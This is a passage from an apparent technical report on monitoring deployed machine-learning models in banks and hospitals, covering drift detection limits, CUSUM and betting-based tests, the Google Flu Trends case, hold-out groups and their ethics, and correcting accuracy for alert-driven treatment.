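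The error in estimated accuracy can depend heavily on the method used. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared several methods on heart images with artificial shifts, using only the two rarest classes. Using average confidence as the estimate gave an error of about 15 percentage points. Adjusting the confidence on labelled data reduced the error to about 10 points, and adjusting it separately for each class reduced it to about 4. Counting the cases above a confidence cutoff chosen on labelled data gave an error of about 3 points. The errors may be smaller for common classes, since rare ones are a hard test, but a hospital could easily miss a 5-point drop in accuracy if its estimate is off by 15 points.

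*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that performance estimates based only on a model's own outputs go wrong because a shift in the data amplifies the model's biases. Its method combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, uses the result in place of the true answers, and measures how often the original model agrees with it. This improved the estimates across several datasets. The method can't detect errors that both models share, and Kelly and colleagues found that different AI models tended to fail on the same questions.

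### Substitutes for the final outcome

Some information about outcomes arrives early. Solozobov lists signs from daily operations, such as complaints and how often staff overrule the system, as well as approximate labels from other sources, such as alerts from card networks. These may reveal a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, but they can also shift for other reasons. Complaints may rise because of a new fee, and overrides may fall because staff have stopped checking the system's decisions.

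The most direct substitute for the final outcomes is the portion that arrives early. Suppose customers have usually reported 40% of frauds within a week. If a bank receives 24 reports about last week's payments, it can estimate that there were 24 / 0.4 = 60 frauds. But if a new button in the bank's app has raised the share reported in the first week to 60%, the true number is 40. Early reports may also be unrepresentative, since people probably notice a stolen $2,000 sooner than a stolen $20. The bank can check for both problems by comparing its early estimates with the final figures once they arrive.

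A substitute can also be systematically wrong, as when US health systems used the cost of patients' care to measure their medical need. The warning model could be checked against transfers to intensive care, which happen quickly and are easy to count, but an alert may itself prompt a transfer.

A bank's evidence about its AI system gets weaker while it waits for outcomes, even if the data doesn't change. Solozobov proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how complete, recent, reliable and representative this evidence is. In a simulated blind period without drift, the score had fallen to 0.418 by day 60, below the paper's minimum of 0.5. The exact figure means little because the weights in the score are a matter of judgement, but a bank that sees no drift alarms for two months still knows less about its system than it did at the start.

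### What no monitor can detect without outcomes

Suppose a drug-resistant infection spreads through the hospital. The same kinds of patients arrive with the same readings as before, but those without an alert are now twice as likely to deteriorate, so the model misses 400 patients instead of 200. No method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs can detect this change.

To see why, compare this hospital with an otherwise identical one that the infection hasn't reached. Both have the same stream of readings, and the model calculates its scores and stated confidence from those readings, so these are the same too. A monitor that doesn't use outcomes therefore receives identical data in both hospitals and must be equally likely to raise an alarm in each. Any alarm in the hospital without the infection is false, so if the monitor is designed to keep the chance of a false alarm to at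 most 1%, its chance of raising an alarm in the infected hospital is also at most 1%.

The argument also applies to a classifier trained to tell old data from new, a martingale, and a second AI model that reads the same inputs. More data or better statistics can't help, because the data contain no trace of the change.

Solozobov's experiment illustrates the limit with 590,540 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov used the first 30 days as a reference, then altered later months in known ways and monitored the inputs, the scores and the model's uncertainty. The monitors detected the changes that affected inputs in every period, but never detected concept drift, in which the inputs stayed the same but different payments were fraudulent. Detecting all the input changes is less impressive than it sounds, because Solozobov made them by adding noise to the data. The failure to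 detect concept drift follows from the argument above and would occur on any dataset.

Natural changes often leave some trace in the inputs. A resistant infection might also raise patients' temperatures, which a monitor could detect. The monitor still couldn't determine how much accuracy had fallen, because the same rise in temperatures could come with many different death rates. Changes in fraud are harder to detect because fraudsters have good reason to make their payments look like everyone else's.

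Complaints and early fraud reports carry some information about outcomes, so the proof doesn't rule out using them as early substitutes. An institution could also obtain a few true outcomes sooner. For example, a bank could phone a random sample of customers about last week's payments instead of waiting for them to complain.

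## Tracking error rates as outcomes arrive

True outcomes can reveal changes that don't appear in a system's inputs, such as the drug-resistant infection that doubled the hospital model's misses without altering any patient's readings. Tracking is simplest when every outcome becomes known and the system doesn't affect it. For example, if a model sorts an insurer's mail and every misdirected letter comes back, the insurer eventually learns whether each decision was right.

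The model has misdirected 5% of its first 10,000 letters when something changes and its error rate doubles to 10%. The obvious figure to watch is the error rate over the model's whole life, but after another 200 letters it is only

(500 + 20) / 10,200 = 5.1%

The lifetime rate doesn't reach 6% until the model has sorted 2,500 letters at the new rate. If the good record had been 100,000 letters long, it would have taken 25,000. A lifetime average therefore reveals a decline more slowly as the record gets longer.

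### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this problem. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The insurer first decides what change it wants to catch, here a rise from 5% to 10%, and then keeps a running sum that starts at zero:

- Each error adds ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69.
- Each correct decision adds ln(0.90/0.95), which subtracts about 0.054.
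- If the sum falls below zero, the insurer resets it to zero.
- If the sum reaches a set level, such as 4, the chart raises an alarm.

Each step is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the new error rate than at the old one. Resetting the sum to zero keeps a long good record from offsetting later errors. Six errors in a row, or ten in 50 letters, are enough to trigger an alarm set at 4.

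At an error rate of 5%, the sum tends to fall by about 0.017 per letter, so it stays near zero. At 10%, it tends to rise by about 0.021 per letter and takes about 160 letters on average to reach 4. This is a little less than the roughly 200 letters that the rate of rise implies, because the sum can't fall below zero during a lucky run.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection:

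| Alarm level | Average letters between false alarms, at 5% errors | Average letters to detect a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 3,900 | 160 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 210 |
| 6 | 31,000 | 255 |

Raising the alarm level by one point adds about 50 letters to the delay but roughly triples the time between false alarms. If the insurer handles 1,000 letters a day, an alarm level of 4 would produce a false alarm about every four days, and a level of 6 would produce one about once a month. Most insurers would probably accept the extra 100 letters of delay to have fewer false alarms.

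The chart works best for changes close to the one the insurer had in mind. With the alarm at 4, it would detect a rise to 15% in about 65 letters, but would take around 600 to detect a rise to only 7%. The insurer also needs to know the old error rate. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest adapting these charts to hospital AI, where the normal rate may vary with the season. They propose predicting each result from the known sources of variation and charting only the difference between the prediction and the result. In their demonstration on a simulated blood-pressure model, a CUSUM chart raises an alarm five patients after a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The delay is this short only because the simulated change was large.

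### Fixed and adaptive windows

Many people find it easier to look at the error rate over a recent window of cases. A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind of control chart, does this in batches. If the insurer checks 200 letters a week, the weekly error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. An alarm limit three standard errors above the usual 5% rate is 9.6%. While the rate stays at 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 375 each week. After the rate doubles to 10%, each week has a slightly better than even chance of raising an alarm, so detection takes about 370 letters on average. A CUSUM chart with the same rate of false alarms would take about 300, and its advantage is larger for smaller changes.

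The length of the window is hard to choose. An average over the last 1,000 letters is steady, but 200 letters after the change it has risen only to 6%. An average over the last 50 reacts quickly, but three chance errors can raise it by six points. Exponentially weighted charts avoid a sharp cutoff by giving each case less weight as it ages, but someone still has to decide how fast the weights should shrink.

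ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the length from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of past results and tries splitting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

√((2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ)) + (2/3m) × ln(2n/δ)

ADWIN discards the older part. Here n is the total number of cases in the window, σ² is the variance of the results, 1/m equals 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ limits the chance of a mistaken cut at each step. So the window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change.

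ADWIN works without being given the old error rate or the size of the change, but it is slower as a result. With 10,000 letters at the old rate and δ at 1%, the formula requires about 1,000 letters at the new rate before ADWIN can be expected to detect the doubling. The insurer would do better with a CUSUM chart if it knows the normal error rate and the size of the change it wants to detect, and with ADWIN if it has little idea of either.

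### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An insurer might instead run an ordinary significance test on all the results so far, and repeat it as new ones come in. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the insurer runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that testing the growing data repeatedly, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that chance to 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and about 37% with 100. If the insurer keeps testing for long enough, a false alarm is certain, because chance will eventually push the results past any fixed number of standard errors.

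Anytime-valid methods let the insurer check the error rate as often as it likes. Solozobov recommends them for banks and other institutions that monitor risk decisions continuously. One such method is a confidence sequence, which gives an updated range for the error rate after each case. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate, however often the insurer checks.

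### Testing whether the risk has passed a limit

Often an institution cares less about whether the error rate has changed than about whether it has become unacceptable. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, propose a test for this, based on betting. As in the tests for changed data, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1, but here the bet is that the error rate is above a tolerated level ε. After each case, the wealth is multiplied by

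1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the result. If the true rate never exceeds ε, Ville's inequality again applies, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

This test is closely related to the CUSUM chart. If ε is 5% and λ is about 1.05, an error doubles the gambler's wealth and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.947. The logarithms of these multipliers, 0.69 and −0.054, are the steps of the CUSUM chart in the example. Unlike the chart's running total, the gambler's wealth isn't reset after a losing run. The test may therefore never raise a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart is certain to raise one eventually.

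Without the reset, a long good record again delays detection. After 10,000 letters at a 5% error rate, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth would be around −167. The gambler would then raise an alarm only after the model had sorted more than 8,000 letters at the 10% rate. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by varying the bets. Their gambler bets nothing while the estimated error rate is below the tolerated level, and can base the estimate on recent cases only.

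The betting test's guarantee doesn't require cases to be independent. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) showed with real forecasts that the guarantee for conformal test martingales can fail on dependent data. But the betting test does assume that the risk stays below the limit at every step, given everything that has happened so far. If errors come in clusters, a bad week can count as a real violation even when the yearly average is below the limit.

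Timans and colleagues compared their test with a plain average that raised an alarm as soon as it passed the tolerated level. In one experiment, a detector had to recognise pictures that didn't belong among ordinary photographs, and the researchers increased the share of such pictures every 200 cases. They tried about 100 settings of the detector, with a tolerated error rate of 10% and a 10% limit on false alarms. The table shows the average delay in cases, and the share of settings for which false alarms exceeded the limit:

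| Recent cases used | Plain average: delay | Plain average: settings over the limit | Betting test: delay | Betting test: settings over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 | 0% |
| 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 | 0% |

The plain average appears to detect changes very quickly with short windows, partly because the researchers counted a false alarm as a negative delay. It was also a weak baseline because it made no allowance for chance. A Shewhart chart, whose limit is several standard errors above the normal rate, would have raised fewer false alarms.

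The other experiments used changes that occurred naturally. One took a model trained on satellite images from 2002–2012 and tested it on images from the next five years, as land use changed. Another tested a model of a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. The betting test again kept false alarms within the limit for every setting. But on the turbine data, a plain average over 200 readings also stayed within the limit and was faster, with an average delay of 293 readings compared with 419 for the betting test. With a window of ten readings, the plain average's false alarms exceeded the limit for 60% of settings. A well-chosen window can therefore beat the betting test, but the operator would have to know in advance which window to choose.

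Collecting a batch of cases before each bet can reduce the number of steps needed to detect a change, but it can also require more cases. In the picture experiment with a window of 200, using ten cases per step instead of one reduced the average delay from 355 steps to 210 but increased the number of cases from 355 to 2,100. Batching is therefore useful mainly when outcomes are plentiful and time is short.

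### Choosing what to track

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of chart. In the hospital example, the model makes 1,200 false alarms and misses 200 patients out of 10,000, for an overall error rate of 14%. Suppose the model runs silently, so nobody acts on its output, and the resistant infection doubles its misses to 400. The overall error rate rises only to 16%, but the error rate among patients without an alert doubles from 2.5% to 5%. With the alarm threshold set at 4, a CUSUM chart of overall errors designed for this change would take about 1,900 admissions on average to detect it. A chart of misses among patients without an alert would take only about 420 admissions.

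Feng and colleagues note that some metrics, such as average error, can be updated after every case, while others, including AUC, require a batch of cases. AUC is very noisy in small batches. If ten of 100 patients deteriorate and the model's true AUC is 0.80, the standard error is nearly 0.09, so chance alone could easily produce a reading of 0.70. If either kind of metric worsens, that also doesn't show whether the mix of patients changed or the relationship between their data and the outcome changed. To tell which changed, Feng and colleagues suggest comparing the original model with a version refitted to cases from after the possible change.

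Separate charts for subgroups can reveal a decline that doesn't show in the overall error rate. If each letter belongs to exactly one group, such as the department it should go to, separate charts produce no more false alarms in total than a single chart, because each letter still appears on only one chart. But detecting a doubled error rate takes about 160 letters from the affected group. If that group accounts for 2% of the mail, the insurer will have handled about 8,000 letters by then.

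Overlapping groups do create extra false alarms. If the insurer divides the same letters in ten ways, such as by department, language and handwriting, it will get about ten times as many. Raising the alarm level from 4 to about 6.2 would bring the total back down, but the average delay would rise from 160 letters to about 270. The betting test has the same problem, because Timans and colleagues' guarantee covers each setting of the detector over time, but not the best or worst of 100 settings at once.

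Waiting for outcomes adds to the time a chart takes to detect a change. Suppose a bank decides 50 cases a day and learns each outcome after 60 days. If a chart needs 160 cases to detect that the error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, it will raise an alarm a little over 63 days after the change. In the first 60 of those days, the bank will make about 300 errors, 150 more than usual. The bank should also enter every case on the chart the same number of days after the decision. If it enters frauds as soon as customers complain but waits 60 days to count a payment as legitimate, the results for the most recent payments will almost all be errors.

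When a model predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking how well it predicts five-day survival. They argue that this substitute doesn't have to meet the standards for substitute outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm from it does much less harm than approving a useless drug. When outcomes are expensive to collect, an institution may not need to check as many of them. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) cites recent work by Zhang and colleagues that uses only a few true outcomes to limit the uncertainty about a model's average risk.

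### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends could be checked against prompt, independent outcomes, yet its estimates were badly wrong for long periods. From 2008 to 2015, it estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness from how often people made certain Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures with a delay of one to two weeks, whereas Google's estimates took about a day.

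*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's engineers used data from 2003–2007 to choose 45 search terms out of 50 million for estimating flu incidence. On new data from 2007–2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But most of the flu in the original data came in winter, so the model could match the official figures by tracking searches that were merely common in winter.

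In spring 2009, swine flu arrived out of season and the model missed it. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* reports that its correlation with the official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave. The updated model Google released that autumn had a correlation of 0.945 for the same wave, but this was weak evidence of improvement because the engineers had used data from that wave to build it. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the updated model accounted for 94% of the variation in national flu figures during the period used to build it, but only 73% in live use.

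The updated model then overestimated the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to Katsikopoulos and colleagues. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated 10.6%, when the official figure was 6.1%. Yet Olson and colleagues found that it accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation that season. That figure is based on correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were exactly double the official figures would have had a perfect correlation of 1.

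Changes to Google's search service probably contributed to the overestimates. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Healthy people or people with colds could then reach flu-related searches with a click, so the same number of searches corresponded to less flu than before. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold tended to rise and fall with the model's errors. News coverage may also have led healthy people to search, but a burst of coverage can't easily explain two years of overestimates.

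A simple CUSUM chart would have revealed the problem. An unbiased model should estimate too high about half the time. To detect a rise in that share to 90%, the chart adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for each week that is too high and subtracts 1.61 for each week that isn't. Whichever eight of the 108 weeks were the exceptions, the sum would have passed an alarm threshold of 4 by the 37th week, in spring 2012, well before the worst errors the following winter. Because the model's errors came in runs, such a chart would raise more false alarms than usual, but checking a flu estimate against official figures takes little effort.

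A comparison with old official data would have made Google Flu Trends look even worse. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a rule that simply repeats the previous week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Google's average error was thus 90% larger than the rule's, which is a skill of −90% on the measure hurricane forecasters use. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because it uses final figures and the CDC revises its first reports as late data come in. With the first reports, where available, the rule was still more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 points against Google's 0.42.

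The searches still contained useful information. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics exaggerated the model's errors by ignoring delays in the official data. Combining Google's estimates with official figures and Google estimates from the previous weeks reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first reports, and using them also improved forecasts for the following weeks in all but two regions. Google updated its model only three times, in 2009, 2013 and 2014, although new official figures were available throughout each flu season.

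## Measuring accuracy when alerts lead to action

Checking Google's flu estimates only required comparing them with the official figures, which came out regardless of how anyone used the estimates. A hospital can't check its model this way when it treats patients after an alert, because the model predicted how those patients would do without early treatment, while the log records how they did with it.

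The hospital first has to decide which missing outcome it wants to know:

- how patients would have done if nobody had treated them
- how they would have done under the hospital's usual care, without the model
- how they would have done under one particular action, such as how many of the survival model's group A would live if they got the treatment

In the hospital example, "no treatment" and "no model" mean the same thing, because nobody received early treatment before the hospital introduced the model. They differ wherever doctors already treat some patients early on their own judgement. Two careful analysts can then get different accuracy figures from the same log if one measures against "no treatment" and the other against "no model".

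### How reliance uses up the evidence

The simplest way to estimate untreated risk is to look at patients who set off an alert but whom staff didn't treat. The more staff rely on the model, the fewer of these patients there are. In the hospital example, with 2,000 alerts that are right 40% of the time:

| Share of alerts that staff act on | Untreated patients with an alert | Margin of error for positive predictive value (95%) |
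|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 90% | 200 | 7 points |
| 99% | 20 | 21 points |
| 100% | 0 | No estimate possible |

These margins assume that staff skip alerts at random. In practice, staff probably skip alerts for patients who look well, so perhaps only 25% of the untreated patients deteriorate, even though 40% of all patients with an alert would deteriorate without treatment.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can sometimes detect a decline from untreated patients alone, despite this bias. This is possible if treatment decisions depend only on the model's prediction and other recorded information, or if the bias stays constant. Suppose untreated patients always deteriorate 15 percentage points less often than the whole alerted group would without treatment. The hospital's estimate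 of 25% is then 15 points too low, but if the estimate falls to 15%, the true rate has also fallen by 10 points.

The bias may change when the model does. A doctor who suspects that the model is getting worse will give more weight to signs the model doesn't use, and this changes which patients go untreated. The researchers simulated a change in doctors' decisions that partly hid a decline in the model's performance, and the decline took longest to detect when both began at the same time.

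They also simulated three levels of reliance on the predictions, which they call trust. At the lowest level, treatment did not depend on the prediction. At the middle level, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. At the highest, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, heavy reliance greatly delayed the alarm, because nearly all of the affected patients were treated and dropped out of the data. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, reliance made little difference, because the change still showed in the data from untreated low-risk patients.

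The method has worked on real data, though for a fairly mild outcome. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm for a version of the model that nobody had updated.

Without correction, a good model can appear very inaccurate when staff rely on it heavily. Ansari and colleagues took a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86 and simulated staff acting on a growing share of its alerts with increasingly effective treatment. The measured AUC fell as low as 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from chance, although the model's predictions never changed. Treatment had prevented deterioration in almost all the patients the model correctly flagged, so most of the deteriorations left in the data were among patients it had ranked as safer.

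### Hold-out groups

A hold-out group provides the evidence that is lost when doctors act on alerts. The hospital hides the model's alerts for a random group of patients, so doctors treat them as they would without the model, but the software still calculates their scores. The share of hidden alerts followed by a deterioration is then an unbiased estimate of the model's positive predictive value under usual care.

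Staff need to see that the model is off for these patients, because a nurse who took the missing alert as a sign of safety might give them less care than they would have received before the model existed. The hospital has to choose the group at admission, from all patients. If it marked the model as off only for patients with a hidden alert, staff could infer the alert from the mark.

The right size depends on the purpose. To measure positive predictive value in the hospital example, only the fifth of held-out patients with a hidden alert count, and each hidden alert costs 0.2 deteriorations that treatment would have prevented:

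| Margin of error (95%) | Hidden alerts needed | Patients held out | Extra deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 92 | 460 | 18 |
| 5 points | 369 | 1,840 | 74 |
| 3 points | 1,024 | 5,120 | 205 |

Halving the margin of error roughly quadruples the harm. The margin in the first row is enough for a hospital that only wants to know whether about 40% or about 20% of its alerts are right.

Updating a model usually takes a larger group, because developers have to fit a whole new score to it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, choose the size that minimises total harm:

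total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of people, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score was fitted to n held-out people. A larger group means more people without a score but a better score for everyone else. If k₂(n) falls towards a minimum c as c + a/n, the cost is lowest at

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

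A population four times as large therefore needs a hold-out group only twice as large.

Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 400,000 pregnancies over five years between updates. Two methods of estimating the best group size gave 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3% of the pregnancies. The expected number of cases differed by only eight out of more than 8,000, so the size doesn't have to be exact. Making the group too large is generally a smaller mistake than making it too small, because a score fitted to very few people can be worse than no score. The numbers are only illustrative, since the researchers had no access to the original patients' data and used synthetic data.

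Hold-out groups can fail if doctors learn what the model looks for and start looking for it in patients without a score. Randomising whole wards or clinics instead of individual patients reduces this problem. The trial described in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* randomises 181 primary care practices. Some give usual care, some show clinicians a flag for patients at elevated risk, and some add prompts for clinicians to make or justify a decision. Patients at the usual-care practices enter the trial at the visit where an alert would have appeared, so the researchers can compare similar patients. But patients at the same practice tend to resemble one another, so this design needs more patients than a trial that randomises individuals.

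### The dispute over withholding alerts

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that hold-out groups are often an ethical necessity. Without one, developers see only the risk that remains after doctors respond to the score, and the same data could fit many levels of untreated risk. Even a full record of treatments may not help, because it seldom shows how far the score influenced each decision. The resulting inaccuracy affects everyone who gets a score, whereas a hold-out group limits the disadvantage to a few people.

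The paper supports this with a proof. Under simplified assumptions about how risks drift, total harm grows in proportion to the population if a score is never updated, is refitted naively, or is managed by any other strategy that leaves a lasting error. With well-chosen hold-out groups and frequent updates, harm grows only as the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population 1,000 times as large suffers about 100 times the harm. The proof doesn't rule out a good causal correction, because the claim that every alternative leaves a lasting error rests on a separate argument in the paper. The proof also adds up harm across people, which many critics of hold-out groups reject.

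The main objection to withholding a model from some patients is that doctors owe each patient the best care available. Ansari and colleagues point out that once staff have built a model into their work, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly give them fewer resources. A clinical trial normally requires equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that there is no equipoise if a model has already proved useful. If it hasn't, they say, there is little reason to use it.

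Asking for consent doesn't fully solve the problem. Volunteers differ from other patients, so a model fitted to them may be worse for everyone else, and consent doesn't make a serious risk acceptable. Assigning whole hospitals gives patients in the same place the same care, but it makes their care depend on where they are treated. Choosing individuals at random without consent gives the best data, but it means not telling patients something they might reasonably expect to be told.

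Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out group is ethical depends on the model. They think one could be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates people's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners see its scores monthly and consider them alongside much other information, so a missing score is unlikely to do immediate harm. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they say a hold-out group would be a "gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", because patients are already in hospital and a delay can be fatal.

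That verdict on the Epic model assumes that its alerts help patients, which is much less certain than that sepsis is dangerous. The original version ranked patients no better than chance when researchers at Michigan scored only the predictions it made before clinicians began to act. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that only a handful of early-warning systems have been tested in rigorous randomised trials. Many such systems did not reduce deaths, and some may have lengthened stays in intensive care. A model can become standard care before anyone has shown that it works, and if its alerts don't help, withholding them harms nobody.

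The best time to settle the question is before a model becomes routine. A hospital can introduce it ward by ward in a random order. The wards still waiting then serve as the hold-out group, and nobody loses care they already had. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh study that introduced a model for emergency admissions in this staged way.

The ethics are different for the survival model, because a hold-out group there would *give* treatment to some patients in group A. If the treatment is scarce, each of those places comes from someone in group B. Suppose the hospital moves 100 places from group B to group A, and about 30 more people in group A survive. With treatment, 80% of group B would survive. If 70% would survive without it, about ten more people in group B die, but if only 45% would, about 35 more die. As long as the hospital doesn't know which is true, assigning some of the places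 by lottery is easier to defend than relying on a score that has never been tested.

### Randomised tests of whether predictions matter

Before measuring how much its predictions distort the record, an institution may want to know whether they distort it at all. It can use the test that Gower-Winter and Krempl propose, with predictions assigned at random. Their sample-size formula, given earlier, finds the number of cases at which the expected chi-squared statistic exactly equals 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Chance will put the actual statistic below that about half the time, which is why an 80% chance of detecting a real effect takes about twice as many cases:

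| Outcome rates | Cases per group, from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 690 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,750 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of cases an institution can collect. They tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treated position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a detectable effect on clicks on the men's pages but not on the women's. In random samples from the men's data, the test found the effect 9% of the time with 10,000 cases and 52% of the time with 100,000. This effect was hard to detect because it was tiny and clicks were very rare, but the example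 shows that a negative result from a small test can be weak evidence that no effect exists.

Hospitals can usually avoid giving doctors made-up predictions by randomly showing or hiding real ones. In the hospital example, 6% of patients deteriorate if staff see the model's alerts and 10% do if they don't, so the formula gives about 350 patients per group. Comparing only patients who set off an alert, whether shown or hidden, requires fewer patients because their rates are further apart, at 20% and 40%. This comparison needs about 40 alerts, or 200 admissions, per group.

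A hold-out group therefore tests for performativity as well as measuring accuracy. A separate test is most useful when it is unclear whether predictions affect outcomes, such as when a bank's default scores slightly change the interest it charges. The separate test also needs outcomes that arrive reasonably soon, but a bank may wait years to learn who defaults. Gower-Winter and Krempl leave delayed and unreliable outcomes for later work.

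### Correcting ordinary records

If withholding alerts is unacceptable, a hospital can try to work out what would have happened without the model from the data it already has. Ansari and colleagues do this by estimating E, the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. They then correct the observed figures:

positive predictive value = observed value − E / P(alert)

sensitivity = 1 − P(deterioration and no alert) / (P(deterioration) − E)

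In the hospital example, the deterioration rate is 6% with the model and would be 10% without it, so E is −0.04. An alert goes off for 20% of patients, and 2% of all patients deteriorate without one. The observed positive predictive value was 20% and the observed sensitivity was 67%. The corrected values are

0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 40%

1 − 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 80%

These are the true figures. The same method corrects specificity from 83% to 87%.

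The difficult part is finding E, since the hospital never sees the 10%. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the effect of the treatment:

E = (effect on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before × share treated before)

Nobody received the treatment before the model arrived, and 20% of patients receive it now. If the treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, E is −0.20 × 0.20, or −0.04. The hospital can't estimate that reduction from the log alone. It might use a trial in which the treatment halved the risk of deterioration. The 20% risk observed in treated patients would then imply a 40% risk without treatment.

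A moderate error in that estimate matters a good deal:

| Share of deteriorations the treatment prevents | Corrected positive predictive value | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 77% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 83% |

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, and the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. Real hospitals have to rely on several assumptions that ordinary records can't confirm:

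- The analysts have accounted for everything that affects both who gets treatment and who deteriorates. If doctors treat the sickest patients first for reasons they don't record, the treatment looks weaker than it is, and so do the alerts.
- The treatment works as well on current patients as it did on those used to estimate its effect.
- The model changes care only through its alerts. This fails if doctors can also see the underlying score.
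- Alerts change outcomes only through the treatment in the analysis. If an alert also makes nurses check a patient more often, some of the benefit goes uncounted.

Errors in the treatment's estimated effect matter less if the model prompts little extra treatment. Ansari and colleagues show that if the error is the same before and after deployment, its influence on positive predictive value is proportional to the number of extra treatments divided by the number of alerts. With a fixed number of intensive-care beds, the model can't increase the number of treatments, so they expect the error to nearly cancel out. But the model changes who gets the beds, and an estimate that was right for the patients who got them before deployment may be wrong for those who get them afterward.

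The method also has a version for hospitals where something else has changed, such as a new laboratory test that leads doctors to treat more patients. This version uses the pre-deployment rate of deterioration among patients without an alert, which is risky if the model is getting worse. Suppose the drug-resistant infection from earlier doubles the misses from 200 to 400. Using the old rate, the hospital would credit the 200 extra deteriorations to the alerts. The model would appear to have improved, with a positive predictive value of 50% and a sensitivity of 83%, when the true figures are 40% and 67%.

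The correction currently handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay. The Epic model rescores each patient several times an hour, so it would need a more elaborate correction.

### Six ways to monitor for a decline

A corrected estimate shows how accurate a model is, but a hospital also needs to notice quickly when accuracy falls. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six procedures for doing this, all based on CUSUM charts. In its example, a model predicts whether a patient will need to return to hospital within 30 days, and the doctor sees the prediction before deciding whether to schedule a follow-up appointment.

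The procedures combine three things to monitor with two sources of data. The table shows what each one has to assume:

| What the chart monitors | Doctors assigned follow-up at random, with known odds | Doctors chose freely |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient could have received either option | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | Every patient could have received either option | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
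| Whether predictions are overconfident in any subgroup | Nothing further | No unrecorded reasons for the choice |

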